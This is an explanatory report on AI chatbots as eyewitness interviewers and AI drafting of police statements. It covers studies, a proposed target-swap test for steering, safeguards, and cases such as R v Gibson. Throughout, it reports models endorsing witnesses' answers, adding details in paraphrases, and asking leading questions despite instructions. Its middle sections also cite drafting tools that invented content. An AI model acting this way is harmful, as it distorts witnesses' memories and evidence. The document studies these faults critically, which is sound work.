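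A good prompt doesn't guarantee that every witness gets the same interview. The researchers had each model respond to every excerpt 30 times. With the new prompt, about 72% of GPT-4's responses to a typical excerpt were of the same question type, whereas a printed form would have the same questions every time. If two customers describe the robbery differently, an investigator would have to check whether the model had asked them different questions.

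GPT-4 did much worse in a live conversation. Järvilehto and colleagues had it conduct 16 interviews in Japanese with *avatars*, simulated children whose answers follow rules based on research with real ones. This time GPT-4 had instructions to ask short, open questions and not to ask leading ones. Only 33% of its questions were of recommended types, compared with 44% for untrained people and 71% for professionals who had practised on the avatars with feedback. Software coded GPT-4's questions while people coded the others, and the two methods agree only moderately, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-4 and the trained professionals is too large to explain that way.

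The avatars were reluctant to talk, and GPT-4 let them change the subject. When one said that it loved anime, GPT-4 asked what it had been watching, and they ended up discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*. When an avatar said "I don't know", GPT-4 sometimes reassured it that it didn't have to talk and then dropped the topic. Each avatar had nine relevant details to disclose, and GPT-4 elicited an average of 1.6, compared with 5.4 for the trained professionals. GPT-4 also elicited very few false details, probably because so much of the conversation was about something else. A low number of false details is therefore not enough to show that an interview went well.

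The researchers suggest that this happens because developers train language models to be helpful and follow the user's lead. An interviewer has to let the witness decide what to report but return to the event when the conversation drifts. Adults who have just seen a robbery are less likely to bring up wholly unrelated topics, but a frightened customer may well talk at length about getting home to their children.

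GPT-4 sometimes lost track of the topic, but it could also ask too directly about what adults suspected. Before each interview, it received a summary of the case, including why adults were worried about the child. In one interview, it asked whether the teacher ever touched the child while playing soccer. GPT-4 had been instructed never to ask leading questions, but this question was leading unless the child had already mentioned touching.

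### Leaving the opening to the model

Language models may be better suited to building rapport than to asking about the event. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) describes two experiments with children who had witnessed a staged event. In the first, either a model or a person wrote the rapport-building questions, and every child then got the same questions about the event. When the model had written the rapport-building questions, the children talked more and gave more detailed answers, and their later recall was more accurate. They liked both kinds of interviewer equally.

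The second experiment used the same rapport questions for everyone, but either the model or a trained person wrote the questions about the event. The model wrote fewer questions and used fewer open prompts. Each of its questions drew more correct details, but the children also made more errors about central details. Such errors are especially serious for police. In the shop robbery, a mistake about who held the weapon would matter much more than one about the colour of the floor. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary from a European crime-prevention institute affiliated with the United Nations, concludes that such tools should assist trained interviewers, not replace them.

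In both experiments, it made no significant difference whether a person or an avatar on a screen asked the questions. If this also holds for adults, police would gain little from giving a chatbot a face and should work on its questions instead.

These results suggest that a model could write the rapport questions, and a trained interviewer or a fixed script could take over before anyone mentions the event. Rapport questions are about the child's interests or how the witness is feeling, so the model can write them without any information about the case that it might pass on to the witness. The improvement in recall may come from the practice children get at giving long answers, which is also the purpose of the practice interview in the NICHD protocol. Adults may need that practice less, so the benefit could be smaller for them.

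### How old the tested models are

All the models named in these studies are more than two years old. Sun and colleagues collected their data with ChatGPT-3.5 between March and October 2023, though Järvilehto and colleagues mistakenly describe that model as GPT-4. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4. Järvilehto and colleagues used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Llama 2, which is also from 2023. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper on rapport came out in January 2026, so it can't have tested any model released since. There seems to be no published trial of a current model interviewing witnesses.

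The results from 2023 are a poor guide to how well a model can now phrase a question. A current model would probably follow an instruction to ask open questions much better than ChatGPT-3.5 did, and would be less likely to ask three questions at once or spend an interview on an irrelevant topic such as penguins. The finding from Chan and colleagues' experiment is less dated, because their GPT-4 chatbot created false memories by doing what its prompt asked. A more capable model with the same prompt could be more persuasive. A police force could also write a milder version of that prompt by accident, for example by asking the chatbot to "encourage the witness and confirm key facts".

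### Writing the instructions

The studies suggest what to include in a prompt for interviewing witnesses to the shop robbery, though nobody has tested these elements together. The prompt should not include the case file.

| Instruction to the model | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| "Ask one short question at a time." | ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both sometimes asked several at once. |
| "Never comment on whether an answer is right, likely or useful." | Confirming feedback increased false memories in the experiment by Chan and colleagues. |
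| "Use the witness's own words and add no details." | The model may otherwise add what usually happens in a robbery. |
| "If the witness says 'He dropped something', ask 'You said he dropped something. Tell me more about that.'" | GPT-4 asked far more invitations when its prompt relied on examples. |
| "If the witness changes the subject, acknowledge it briefly and return to the last thing they said about the event." | GPT-4 followed the avatars onto other topics. |
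| "If the witness doesn't know, accept that and ask what else they remember." | GPT-4 sometimes gave up on the event after an "I don't know". |

A prompt like this makes bad questions less likely but can't rule them out. ChatGPT-3.5 asked mostly closed questions even though it was instructed to ask open ones, and GPT-4's prompt in the avatar interviews had banned leading questions. Developers can add an ordinary program that checks each draft question before the witness sees it. If the draft begins with "Did" or "Was", or contains a noun the witness hasn't used, the program can replace it with a fixed prompt such as "Is there more you can tell me?" The customer would never see "Was he wearing a baseball cap?", even if the model wrote it. The check would still miss questions that misuse the witness's own words, as could happen with the phone that a customer first mistook for a gun.

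## Testing whether an automated interviewer steers toward a target

A police force can't tell whether its chatbot steers witnesses just by writing a careful prompt and reading the chatbot's questions. Experiments with human interviewers show that an interviewer's beliefs can change a witness's account even when the questions look much the same.

### What an interviewer's beliefs do to an account

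In one experiment, interviewers each questioned four children about a party that only the first three had attended. Most assumed that the fourth had been there too and asked questions to confirm it. Of the children who hadn't attended, 60% said they had, and 85% of the interviewers wrongly concluded that all four had been there. The interviewers had picked up their target from the earlier interviews, as an officer might come to expect a cap after three customers mention one.

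Beliefs also affect how people judge the answers. The review *Controlling for Confirmation Bias in Child Sexual Abuse Interviews* reports that Hill and colleagues found that people who expected a suspect to be guilty asked more questions that presumed guilt. Participants then judged suspects who had answered those questions to be guiltier than suspects who had answered neutral ones, so the expectation seemed self-fulfilling.

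Skilled interviewers may be less vulnerable to confirmation bias. In *Skill in interviewing reduces confirmation bias*, Powell, Hughes-Scholes and Sharman first tested how well interviewers kept to open questions, then had them question children about a staged event. Half of the interviewers received some true and some false information beforehand. The information affected only the interviewers who had been poor at open questions, and those who received it asked fewer of them.

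The 1999 guide from the National Institute of Justice suggests that interviewers review the available case information before they question a witness. In *blind interviewing*, the interviewer knows nothing about the case. *Ignorance is bliss when conducting witness interviews* (2016), a news item from Florida International University, describes an experiment comparing the two approaches. Witnesses to a mock crime answered questions either shortly afterwards or a week later. Blind interviewers obtained more correct information than even those who had been given correct facts about the crime. The interviewers' behaviour differed only in the first question, which blind interviewers more often asked in a non-suggestive way.

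Two papers from 2024 appear to report the same later experiment, so they aren't independent evidence. Student interviewers received correct facts, false facts or no facts about the case, and some were also warned to avoid suggestive questions. Rivard, LaBat and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of pre-interview knowledge and instructions on interviewer memory*, found that case facts made no significant difference to the type or quality of the questions. The warning reduced suggestive questions whether or not the interviewers had been given facts. A week later, the interviewers who had received no facts remembered what their witnesses had told them more accurately than the others did.

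The second paper, *The delayed impact of informed versus blind interviewing on eyewitness memory* (Rivard, Carlson and colleagues, 2024), reports what the witnesses themselves remembered a week after the interview. Those questioned by blind interviewers recalled more details than those questioned by interviewers who had been given false facts. They were also more accurate, but only if the interviewers had received the warning. Withholding the case facts therefore seems to work best when interviewers are also told not to suggest anything.

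It isn't clear why the accounts differed when the questions were nearly the same. Interviewers who think they already know what happened may listen less closely and follow up less, which would also explain their poorer memory of the interview. A language model won't become inattentive in that sense, but its output does depend on the text in its prompt. Nobody seems to have compared blind and informed language models as witness interviewers.

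### Where a target can enter an automated interview

A target can get into an automated interview in at least seven ways. Much of the evidence comes from tests of sycophancy and from research interviews in which social scientists use a language model to ask people about their work or opinions, so applying it to witnesses is an inference.

| Way in | In the shop robbery | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
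| The brief | The prompt says, "Find out about the man in the cap." | Research interviews |
| Case files | The chatbot can read another customer's statement about a cap. | Human interviewers with case facts |
| Choice of topic | The chatbot asks six questions about the robber's head and none about the car. | Research interviews |
| Assumed details | "What colour was his hat?" | Experiments with human witnesses |
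| Agreement with the witness | The customer says "maybe a cap", and the chatbot replies, "That fits." | Research interviews and experiments with human witnesses |
| Summaries that add detail | "So he had his cap pulled down." | Research interviews |
| Drift over many turns | "Maybe a cap" becomes "the cap" in the chatbot's notes, and later questions rely on the notes. | Sycophancy tests |

Small changes to an automated interviewer's prompt can have unintended effects. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues compared five interviews about politics by GPT-4 with six by students. GPT-4 had asked suitable follow-up questions about unclear answers in earlier tests, but mostly failed to in the experiment, which the researchers take as a warning about minor changes to prompts. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, also reports that different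 prompts can greatly change how an interviewer behaves.

Some systems choose topics by calculation. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an interviewer that tries to maximise a score:

U = αC − βL + γE

C is how fully the interview covers a list of topics chosen in advance, E is how fully it covers relevant new topics that the interviewee raises, and L is the burden of answering the questions. The weights α, β and γ set how much each matters. Every two turns, the system simulates three possible continuations of the conversation, including the interviewee's answers, and favours the most promising direction. In one example, a simulated lawyer's actual answer differed from the predicted one, but the interviewer kept to its planned theme.

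That is reasonable in a study of how people use AI at work. In a robbery interview, a topic list that included "getaway car" could lead the system to keep asking about a car, unless its designers counted "I didn't see one" as a complete answer. The predicted answers would also reflect what usually happens in robberies.

Sycophancy pulls the model toward what the witness says, while steering pulls it toward what the police believe. If the customer says "maybe a cap" and the brief also mentions one, both effects push the model to confirm the cap. Even without a brief, the model's agreement can turn a guess into a firm statement.

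In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice chatbot interviewed 15 students about using AI. It often praised the effort behind an answer and endorsed its content in the same turn. After one student described AI-generated data and training simulations, it called these great examples and added something the student hadn't said, that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". Wuttke and colleagues studied interviews by GPT-4 and by students. They told GPT-4 not to judge whether answers were right or wrong, but it still called one respondent's definition of politics "quite insightful". GPT-4 committed 67% of the violations of that rule, while the student interviewers committed 75% of the violations that involved suggesting an answer, so neither kind of interviewer was neutral.

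*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, separates acknowledging a person's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. When a witness mentions a gun, an interviewer can say "That sounds frightening" without confirming that there was one. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), measuring sycophancy requires knowing whether the user's claim is true, because confirming a correct claim is helpful rather than sycophantic. A witness interviewer can't know whether a claim is true, so a reviewer can count every endorsement of a detail as a fault, even if the detail later proves correct.

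Milne and May, who study police interviewing, wrote in 2026 that their ongoing research finds recall is less accurate and contains more errors when a sycophantic system validates and elaborates an account. They gave no figures.

Language models produce leading paraphrases too. One of Wuttke and colleagues' respondents praised democracy for being less corrupt than in other countries and mentioned a recent election in Russia. GPT-4 summarised this as a contrast with "less transparent elections elsewhere", although the respondent hadn't mentioned transparency. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a student talked about "creating an input for the AI", and the chatbot called it "prompt engineering". These changes are harmless in a conversation about politics or careers, but replacing "took" with "grabbed" in the shop interview was the same kind of change.

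Drift is the least certain of the seven. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could answer correctly. A user who stated wrong opinions over several rounds changed more of the models' answers than one who did so in a single round. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes other studies in which models accepted users' false suggestions and compounded the errors in later turns. In all these studies, a user was pushing the model, which witnesses seldom do. A system that keeps notes is probably a closer parallel. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that memory and feedback loops, which help a system adapt to its user, can also let sycophancy build up.

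### The target-swap test

A tester can measure steering by giving the same interviewer different targets and checking whether the witnesses' accounts change with the target. Suppose volunteers watch a film of a robbery in which the robber wears no hat and carries nothing on his back. Target A, a baseball cap, and target B, a rucksack, are then both false.

1. Randomly assign the volunteers to three groups.
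2. Give the interviewer no target for the first group. For the second, add "Other information suggests that the robber wore a baseball cap" to its brief. For the third, add the same sentence with a rucksack.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the version of the model, its settings and the delay after the film.
4. Have scorers who don't know which brief the interviewer had record whether each witness reported a cap. Decide beforehand whether "something on his head" counts.
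5. A week later, have an interviewer with no target ask every witness for a free account.

The amount of steering is then:

Steering toward A = P(A reported | brief A) − P(A reported | brief B)

The first term is the share of witnesses who report a cap when the brief mentions a cap, and the second is the share who report a cap when the brief mentions a rucksack. The table gives invented results for 100 witnesses in each group.

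| Interviewer's brief | Witnesses who report a cap | Witnesses who report a rucksack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No target | 5 | 4 |
| A: baseball cap | 18 | 5 |
| B: rucksack | 6 | 15 |

Steering toward the cap is 18% − 6% = 12 percentage points. The result needs a margin of error because chance alone can produce a sizeable difference between groups of 100. The standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 100), or about 4.5 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 21 points. The interviewer almost certainly steers, but the effect could be small or very large.

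Comparing brief A with brief B, and not just with no target, separates the effect of this particular target from the effect of having any target. A chatbot with something to confirm might ask more closed questions, which could draw more guesses of every kind, including guesses about caps. The group with no target can help show whether brief B itself reduced reports of caps. If that group had reported 15 caps, the low figure under brief B would suggest that questions about the rucksack had displaced discussion of headgear, and the 12-point difference would overstate the harm.

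False targets make the result easier to interpret. If the robber was bareheaded, every report of a cap is wrong, but if he wore one, a question about it might remind some witnesses of something they really saw. In a real case, the interviewer has no information about whether its target is true, so one that steers toward false targets is likely to steer toward true ones too, and its witnesses' agreement will be weaker evidence in both cases.

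If the 12-point difference remains in the free account a week later, it is less likely that witnesses were only complying.

An effect of this size would matter in a large incident. If the chatbot interviewed forty customers with the cap in its brief, about seven would report a cap that didn't exist, compared with two or three under brief B. A detective might well treat seven matching reports as independent confirmation, even though one sentence in the prompt caused most of them.

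A difference of zero would need just as much care to interpret. If six witnesses in each group reported a cap, the 95% interval would still run from about −7 to +7 points. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 1,100 witnesses in each group. A force should therefore decide before the test how much steering it could tolerate and recruit enough people to detect that amount.

One pair of targets isn't enough, because some details are easier to suggest than others. The same data give a second estimate, of 10 percentage points (15% − 5%) of steering toward the rucksack. Further pairs could include a weapon, a car and an accomplice. To test a prelineup interview, the briefs could describe two innocent suspects, and scorers could compare how closely each witness's description matches each suspect.

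### Why the test also needs the transcripts

The number of false reports measures how much an interviewer steers, but not how. To find that out, a reviewer needs to check the transcript as they would for an officer's interview, noting who first mentioned each important detail and what share of the questions were leading.

Suppose that in the invented test the chatbot was the first to mention a cap in 11 of the 18 interviews where the witness reported one, and the witness was first in the other seven. Under brief B, the witness was first in all six. The excess comes almost entirely from interviews in which the chatbot introduced the cap, so preventing it from introducing details the witness hasn't mentioned would probably remove most of the excess. This is only a clue, because some of those 11 witnesses might have mentioned a cap anyway. If the witness had been first in all 18, the reviewer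 should instead look at how the chatbot chose topics, for example by counting how often it returned to the robber's head.

Someone who reads only the transcripts could miss steering altogether. In the 2016 experiment, blind and informed interviewers got different amounts of correct information, although their questions differed only at the start. Searching witnesses' answers for the interviewer's own words would also have missed most of the effect of Loftus's question about "twelve demonstrators".

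A test that looks only at volunteers' reports can also miss steering. If the film shows the robber's bare head clearly for a minute, volunteers may reject every leading question about a cap, even though witnesses who caught only a glimpse might have agreed that the robber wore one. The leading questions would still appear in the transcripts.

Average scores for question quality can hide such problems too, because a single question about a cap can affect a whole account. Anugraha and colleagues had a language model rate the questions from their study of 70 workers, half of whom spoke to SparkMe and half to a rival system, MimiTalk. On a three-point scale where 3 means no leading, the averages were 2.96 and 2.97, and only five questions got the lowest score. But when five experts read 20 of the transcripts, some commented that SparkMe's questions could be wordy or heavily framed in ways that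 might restrict people's answers.

### What simulated witnesses can and can't test

Recruiting hundreds of volunteers is slow, so it makes sense to find the obvious faults first. The quickest way is to replay fixed conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* gives each model the same context and next message, then scores a single reply, so that any two models can be compared on identical material. A tester could do this with a partial transcript that ends with "He had a dark jacket" and have the model write its next question many times under each of the three briefs. If the model asks about headgear in 40% of its replies under brief A and 5% under brief B, the brief is affecting the questions.

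Replays stop after one question, so they can't reveal drift. To detect it, a tester can have a second language model play the witness. Anugraha and colleagues created 200 simulated workers from survey responses and told them to answer briefly from their profiles. A tester could similarly give a simulated witness a list of what it saw in the robbery, including a jacket but no cap. Thousands of interviews would show whether the interviewer introduces the cap, how soon, and whether it does so more often after a vague answer.

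Tests with simulated witnesses would not show how often a person would come to report the cap. A simulated witness has no memory that fades and no mental image of a cap that it could mistake for a memory. Its designers determine how readily it agrees, whether they mean to or not. Language models often accept false suggestions from users, so a simulated witness that agrees there was a cap may show only that the model playing it is sycophantic. A simulated witness that always sticks to its list would make even a badly leading interviewer look safe.

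Anugraha and colleagues acknowledge that simulated interviewees may respond differently from people. In their tests with simulated workers, SparkMe covered 98% of the planned topics and MimiTalk 90%. When real workers rated coverage on a five-point scale, the averages were 4.4 and 3.1. The order was the same, but the difference looked much larger in the workers' ratings, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Even the order might not hold for false reports, because they depend so heavily on human memory. Simulations can therefore rule out a bad interviewer, but tests with people are needed to show that the remaining ones don't distort memory.

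### Safeguards and what they cost

No published trial seems to have used a target-swap test to compare safeguards for AI witness interviewers, though some of these safeguards have been tested in other ways.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold case facts | Targets from the brief and the case files | The chatbot can't ask about a specific gap in the investigation. | With human interviewers |
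| Approved question list | New topics and badly worded main questions | Unexpected answers may get no follow-up. | In research interviews, but not for steering |
| Checker that blocks new details | Assumed details and summaries that add to the account | Delays, and some good questions blocked | Not for witness interviews |
| No evaluative feedback | Confirmation of guesses and mistakes | The conversation may feel cold. | The harm of confirming feedback, but not this remedy in a language model |
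| Handover to a person | Persisting when the witness is upset, confused or has something unusual to report | Staff time | Not for steering |

Withholding case facts from the chatbot is the easiest safeguard and the best supported, though all the evidence comes from studies of people. It can't remove the general patterns about robberies that the model has learned. It may also seem wasteful when police urgently need to know about a car that another witness saw. If so, the chatbot can finish the open part of the interview before a person decides whether asking about the car is worth the risk of leading the witness.

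Giving the interviewer several competing possibilities, so that it doesn't fix on one, may not improve its questions. *Effects of combining feedback and hypothesis-testing* tested a version of this with Chinese university students who interviewed simulated children about suspected abuse. Students who first built alternative hypotheses asked an average of 17.3 questions of types that experts advise against, compared with 15.3 for students who had no training. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The researchers suggest that testing hypotheses may encourage closed questions. A prompt that lists "cap, hood or bare head" could also lead an automated interviewer to ask closed questions.

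A model given an approved list of questions can still write follow-ups. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a fixed set of open main questions. The model wrote only the probes between them, and rephrased a main question when an earlier answer made that necessary. They randomly assigned 41 students to a text-chat interview with this system or with a person. The chatbot asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65% more text, but the researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were. The experiment shows that the design works as an interview, but it doesn't show that the design is neutral, because the researchers didn't check whether the extra questions were leading.

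A fully scripted chatbot may get answers nearly as detailed as those a language model gets. In *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?*, Cuevas Villalba, Brown and colleagues assigned 399 people to a rule-based chatbot or one of two that used a language model. They found little evidence of a difference in the richness of the answers, although people had a better experience with the language model's follow-ups. In the Spot experiment, by contrast, tailored follow-ups doubled the number of descriptive details, so how much detail a script loses probably depends on the subject and on how good the fixed questions are.

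Zhang and colleagues told their chatbot to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with a question contained more than one. They therefore suggest adding a checker for draft questions, though they haven't tested one. They warn that checking takes time, which matters in a spoken interview, where long pauses already confused people, so they suggest running the check while the interviewee is still talking. A check for new details can't finish that early because it has to compare the question with the whole answer, but a short wait is acceptable in a typed interview.

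MimiTalk gives some idea of the drawbacks a checker might have. One of its two language models sets and enforces limits, while the other writes the questions. The five experts gave it 4.2 out of 5 for leaving the account to the interviewee, compared with 3.8 for SparkMe, a difference that could have been due to chance. They rated its follow-up questions much lower than SparkMe's, at 2.7 compared with 3.9. The systems differ in other ways too, but a tightly controlled interviewer may well be more neutral and worse at getting people to say more.

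GPT-4 kept praising answers after Wuttke and colleagues told it not to judge them, so evaluative feedback is easier to remove with a program than with an instruction. The program could delete everything except the question and add a fixed acknowledgement, such as "Thank you", after every answer. Some people would like this less. Zhang and colleagues' participants felt that the chatbot was listening when it paraphrased them, though they found its repeated "wow, that's interesting" hollow. Quoting the witness's exact words would show attention with less risk of steering than a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues also suggest praising people's effort instead of the content of their answers. That may suit research interviews, but with witnesses it carries the same risk as an officer saying "That's really helpful".

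Handing the interview over to a person helps only if that person can do more than read out the chatbot's questions, which is what the assistant did in Sun and colleagues' experiment with children. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a researcher chose from up to three follow-up questions written by GPT-4o, decided when to ask one, and added nothing of substance. A trained interviewer in that role could reject a leading question. But an officer who has read the case file knows the target and could steer toward it, so whoever takes over should also be blind to the case, at least until the witness has finished a free account.

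Someone also has to watch for malfunctions. On the first day of Guven and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and revised the system. They ran the model on their own computers partly because companies can update commercial models without notice, which could change the interviewer halfway through a study. Such an update could also invalidate a police force's earlier target-swap result. A force should insist on a fixed model version and repeat at least the replay test whenever the model, the prompt or the checker changes.

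## Recording the account and turning it into a statement

A reviewer needs the questions as well as the answers to check whether an officer or a chatbot led a witness. If the officer's notebook contains only "dark jacket, baseball cap", the customer may have mentioned the cap unprompted or only said yes when asked about it.

Even a good answer is less useful if the notes leave out the question. In the invented figures given earlier, witnesses were 25 times as likely to volunteer a cap if the robber wore one as if he didn't, but only 3.2 times as likely to say yes to "He had a cap on, didn't he?" Suppose a detective has only these notes, and thinks it equally likely that the officer let the customer talk or asked the leading question. A cap would then appear in the notes 65% of the time if the robber wore one and 13.5% of the time if he didn't, a ratio of 4.8. If the chance of a cap was 20%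 beforehand, the note raises it to 55%. A recording of the customer volunteering the cap would raise it to 86%. Officers who interview well therefore have the most to gain from a recording, because without one the detective can't distinguish their interviews from careless ones.

### What to keep

The American Psychology-Law Society recommends that police video-record the prelineup interview. A usable record also covers what the interviewer and the witness had heard before the interview, and what happened to the account afterwards.

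| | Human interview | Automated interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | Complete audio or video, including pauses and interruptions | Every message in order, plus the audio if the witness spoke |
| The interviewer | Who asked the questions and who else was present | The exact model version, its settings and any program that checked its questions |
| What the interviewer knew | Radio messages, other witnesses' accounts, briefings | The full instructions and every document or note the model could read |
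| Times | The event, the start and end of the interview, any breaks | The same, plus the time of each message |
| Earlier conversations | Call handlers, other officers, other witnesses, news and social media | The same, plus earlier sessions with the chatbot |
| Changes | Every draft of the statement and who altered it | The same, plus the witness's edits and any questions the checker blocked |

The automated record has to be saved at the time, because a police force can't recover a missing prompt by asking the model afterwards why it mentioned a cap. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) points out that a model may generate an explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced the original answer.

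California Penal Code section 13663 requires police to keep early drafts and audit trails when they use AI to generate an official report, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The section covers software that drafts police narratives from camera recordings, so it may well not apply to a chatbot that questions witnesses by text.

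### How a neutral interview can produce a slanted statement

In England and Wales, police officers often write the witness's statement, and the witness then signs it. The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, consider this perfectly proper if the statement accurately reflects the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and keeps to facts, without unauthorised opinion or argument. The witness must also read the statement, or hear it read, before signing a declaration that it is true.

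An honest officer can change a witness's account without noticing. Suppose the officer asks the customer what the robber was wearing, and the customer replies, "A dark jacket. Maybe something on his head, I couldn't really see from the fridges." The officer writes, "The male was wearing a dark jacket and headwear." The question was neutral and the officer made nothing up, but the statement omits the customer's doubt and poor view. A colleague looking for a man in a cap could easily treat "headwear" as a match.

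Turning questions and answers into continuous prose also makes every detail look volunteered. If the officer asked about a car and the customer said no, the statement might include "I did not see a car", as though the customer had mentioned it unprompted.

Having the witness check the draft is only a partial remedy. A tired customer may sign a statement that says "headwear" because the word seems close enough or because they assume the officer knows how to write a statement. The draft can also misinform the customer, who is reading about the robbery in someone else's words and may later remember the headwear as something they saw. A better check is to note beside each sentence the time in the recording it came from, and have a second person compare the statement with the recording. The reviewer should look for doubts the witness expressed that are missing from the statement, as well as for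 added facts.

AI drafting creates similar problems. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied a tool called ADA at Hertfordshire Constabulary. An officer interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video link. ADA transcribed the audio and drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. The officer then checked the draft and agreed it with the victim.

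The drafts had few spelling or grammatical errors but often failed to set out the context and story of each incident clearly. They contained omissions and small errors, including some invented content. Most were academic in style and used words that witnesses don't normally use, although a statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, including any swearing. ADA also worked only from audio, so it couldn't include anything the officer saw on the screen.

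Officers who struggled with writing found the tool helpful, but experienced officers wrote better statements than it did. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* adds that the AI statements were less readable than the average officer's. That doesn't make the officers' statements more faithful to what the victims said, since a sentence can be readable and still unfaithful, like the one about headwear. The evaluation covered only the first version of ADA, and a revised version was ready for trials by the time the findings were published in March 2025.

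Some invented details are more serious than odd wording. *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing*, from the British law reform charity JUSTICE, reports that tools drafting statements from body-camera audio have placed a police officer at a scene where that officer never was. Checking every sentence against the recording would catch this, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that extra checking cancelled out some of the time the tool saved.

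### R v Gibson

In *R v Gibson* [2026] EWCA Crim 1302, an officer used AI to slant a statement deliberately. Jerome Gibson pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property, and received a 44-month prison sentence. At the sentencing hearing, the prosecution relied on a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected the victim.

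According to Dolan and Hill, the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer wanted the statement to meet the higher harm category for sentencing and quoted from the sentencing guideline. The stated goal was to get the highest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep".

Gibson sought permission to appeal against his sentence, partly because of this statement. In its judgment of 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal found that the statement drew on what the victim had said but read very much like rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge had recognised this and relied on only two points from it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The court was satisfied that she had made both points in her interview and that the statement had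 not increased the sentence, so this ground of appeal failed.

The court nevertheless called the officer's conduct "deplorable". It said that the police must never produce witness statements "in this way", and that nobody should use such a statement as evidence in a criminal case. The officer has left frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases.

The words "in this way" leave open how far the ruling restricts AI drafting in general. Dolan and Hill think the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, and that AI was only the means. That seems right, because an officer could have written the same statement by hand with the same aim. A prompt that asks for a short factual summary in the victim's own words is a different case, though the summary would still need checking for errors.

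The Gibson officer wanted a particular sentence, rather than a detail such as a cap, and introduced it after the interview, so a reviewer who read only the interview questions would have missed it. The surviving prompt revealed the officer's purpose, and the courts could compare the statement with the interview.

A police force can test a drafting tool for this kind of slant without recruiting any witnesses. It could give the tool the same transcript with two different briefs, one neutral and one that mentions the offence the police hope to prove, and have it write many drafts from each. Reviewers who don't know which brief produced a draft would then count the facts it added, the details it left out and the witness's doubts it dropped.

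### What the 2026 pause covers

Police chiefs had begun restricting AI drafting before the judgment in *Gibson*. According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), Alex Murray, who heads the national centre PoliceAI, said in early June 2026 that some forces had received instructions to halt AI drafting of documents such as court statements, because the technology might not be reliable enough. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. Articles about the pause were still circulating in October, but the instruction dates from June.

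Reports differ on how many forces the pause covers. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) describes an order to forces across England and Wales, and cites the *Financial Times*'s claim that several had adopted commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them. Police Professional describes the pause as applying to only some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

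The pause as reported doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that questions witnesses, because officers prepare a court statement after the interview. IBTimes UK's broader phrase, "other criminal justice tasks", could include one. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) contains a separate rule that is easier to apply. It tells officers not to use Copilot to create, review or edit material that forms part of the evidential process without specific approval. An account that Copilot obtained from a witness would presumably be such material.

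Police can still get approval for some AI drafting. The College of Policing advises forces planning to introduce it to make sure prosecutors are willing to receive AI-assisted witness statements. PoliceAI is developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

A Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly using AI to create evidential material in several cases. The detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions are under review. No charges had been brought as of August. Derbyshire Police have not named the detective, and it is unclear whether this is the officer in *Gibson*.

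### Leading questions and English courts

English courts can admit an answer even if the interviewer led the witness to it. Under section 27 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, a court can let children and other vulnerable or intimidated witnesses give their main evidence through a recorded interview. The judge must exclude the recording, or part of it, if admitting it would be against the interests of justice. In *R v K* (2006), the Court of Appeal treated reliability as the main consideration when interviewers had broken the official guidance. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could still be sure that the witness had given a credible and accurate account.

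If a complete recording shows that the interviewer introduced a detail, such as a cap, in the twentieth minute, the judge may be able to cut that exchange and keep the rest. But if the witness adopted the detail, it may recur throughout the rest of the interview, and cutting the question won't remove its effect.

Most adult witnesses give a written statement and later testify in person. The lawyer who calls them generally can't ask leading questions about disputed facts, but this rule doesn't cover leading questions that an officer asked months earlier. The customer could tell the court about the cap in answer to an open question, and without a recording of the first interview, the defence might never learn where that detail came from.

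Witnesses can now also get suggestions from their own AI tools. In *R v FGD* [2026] EWCA Crim 918, the complainant in a rape trial used one to summarise her recollection and produce likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The defence argued that nobody could separate her own evidence from the AI's, and the trial judge halted the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial, although Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* reports that the court considered the complainant's use of AI impermissible coaching.

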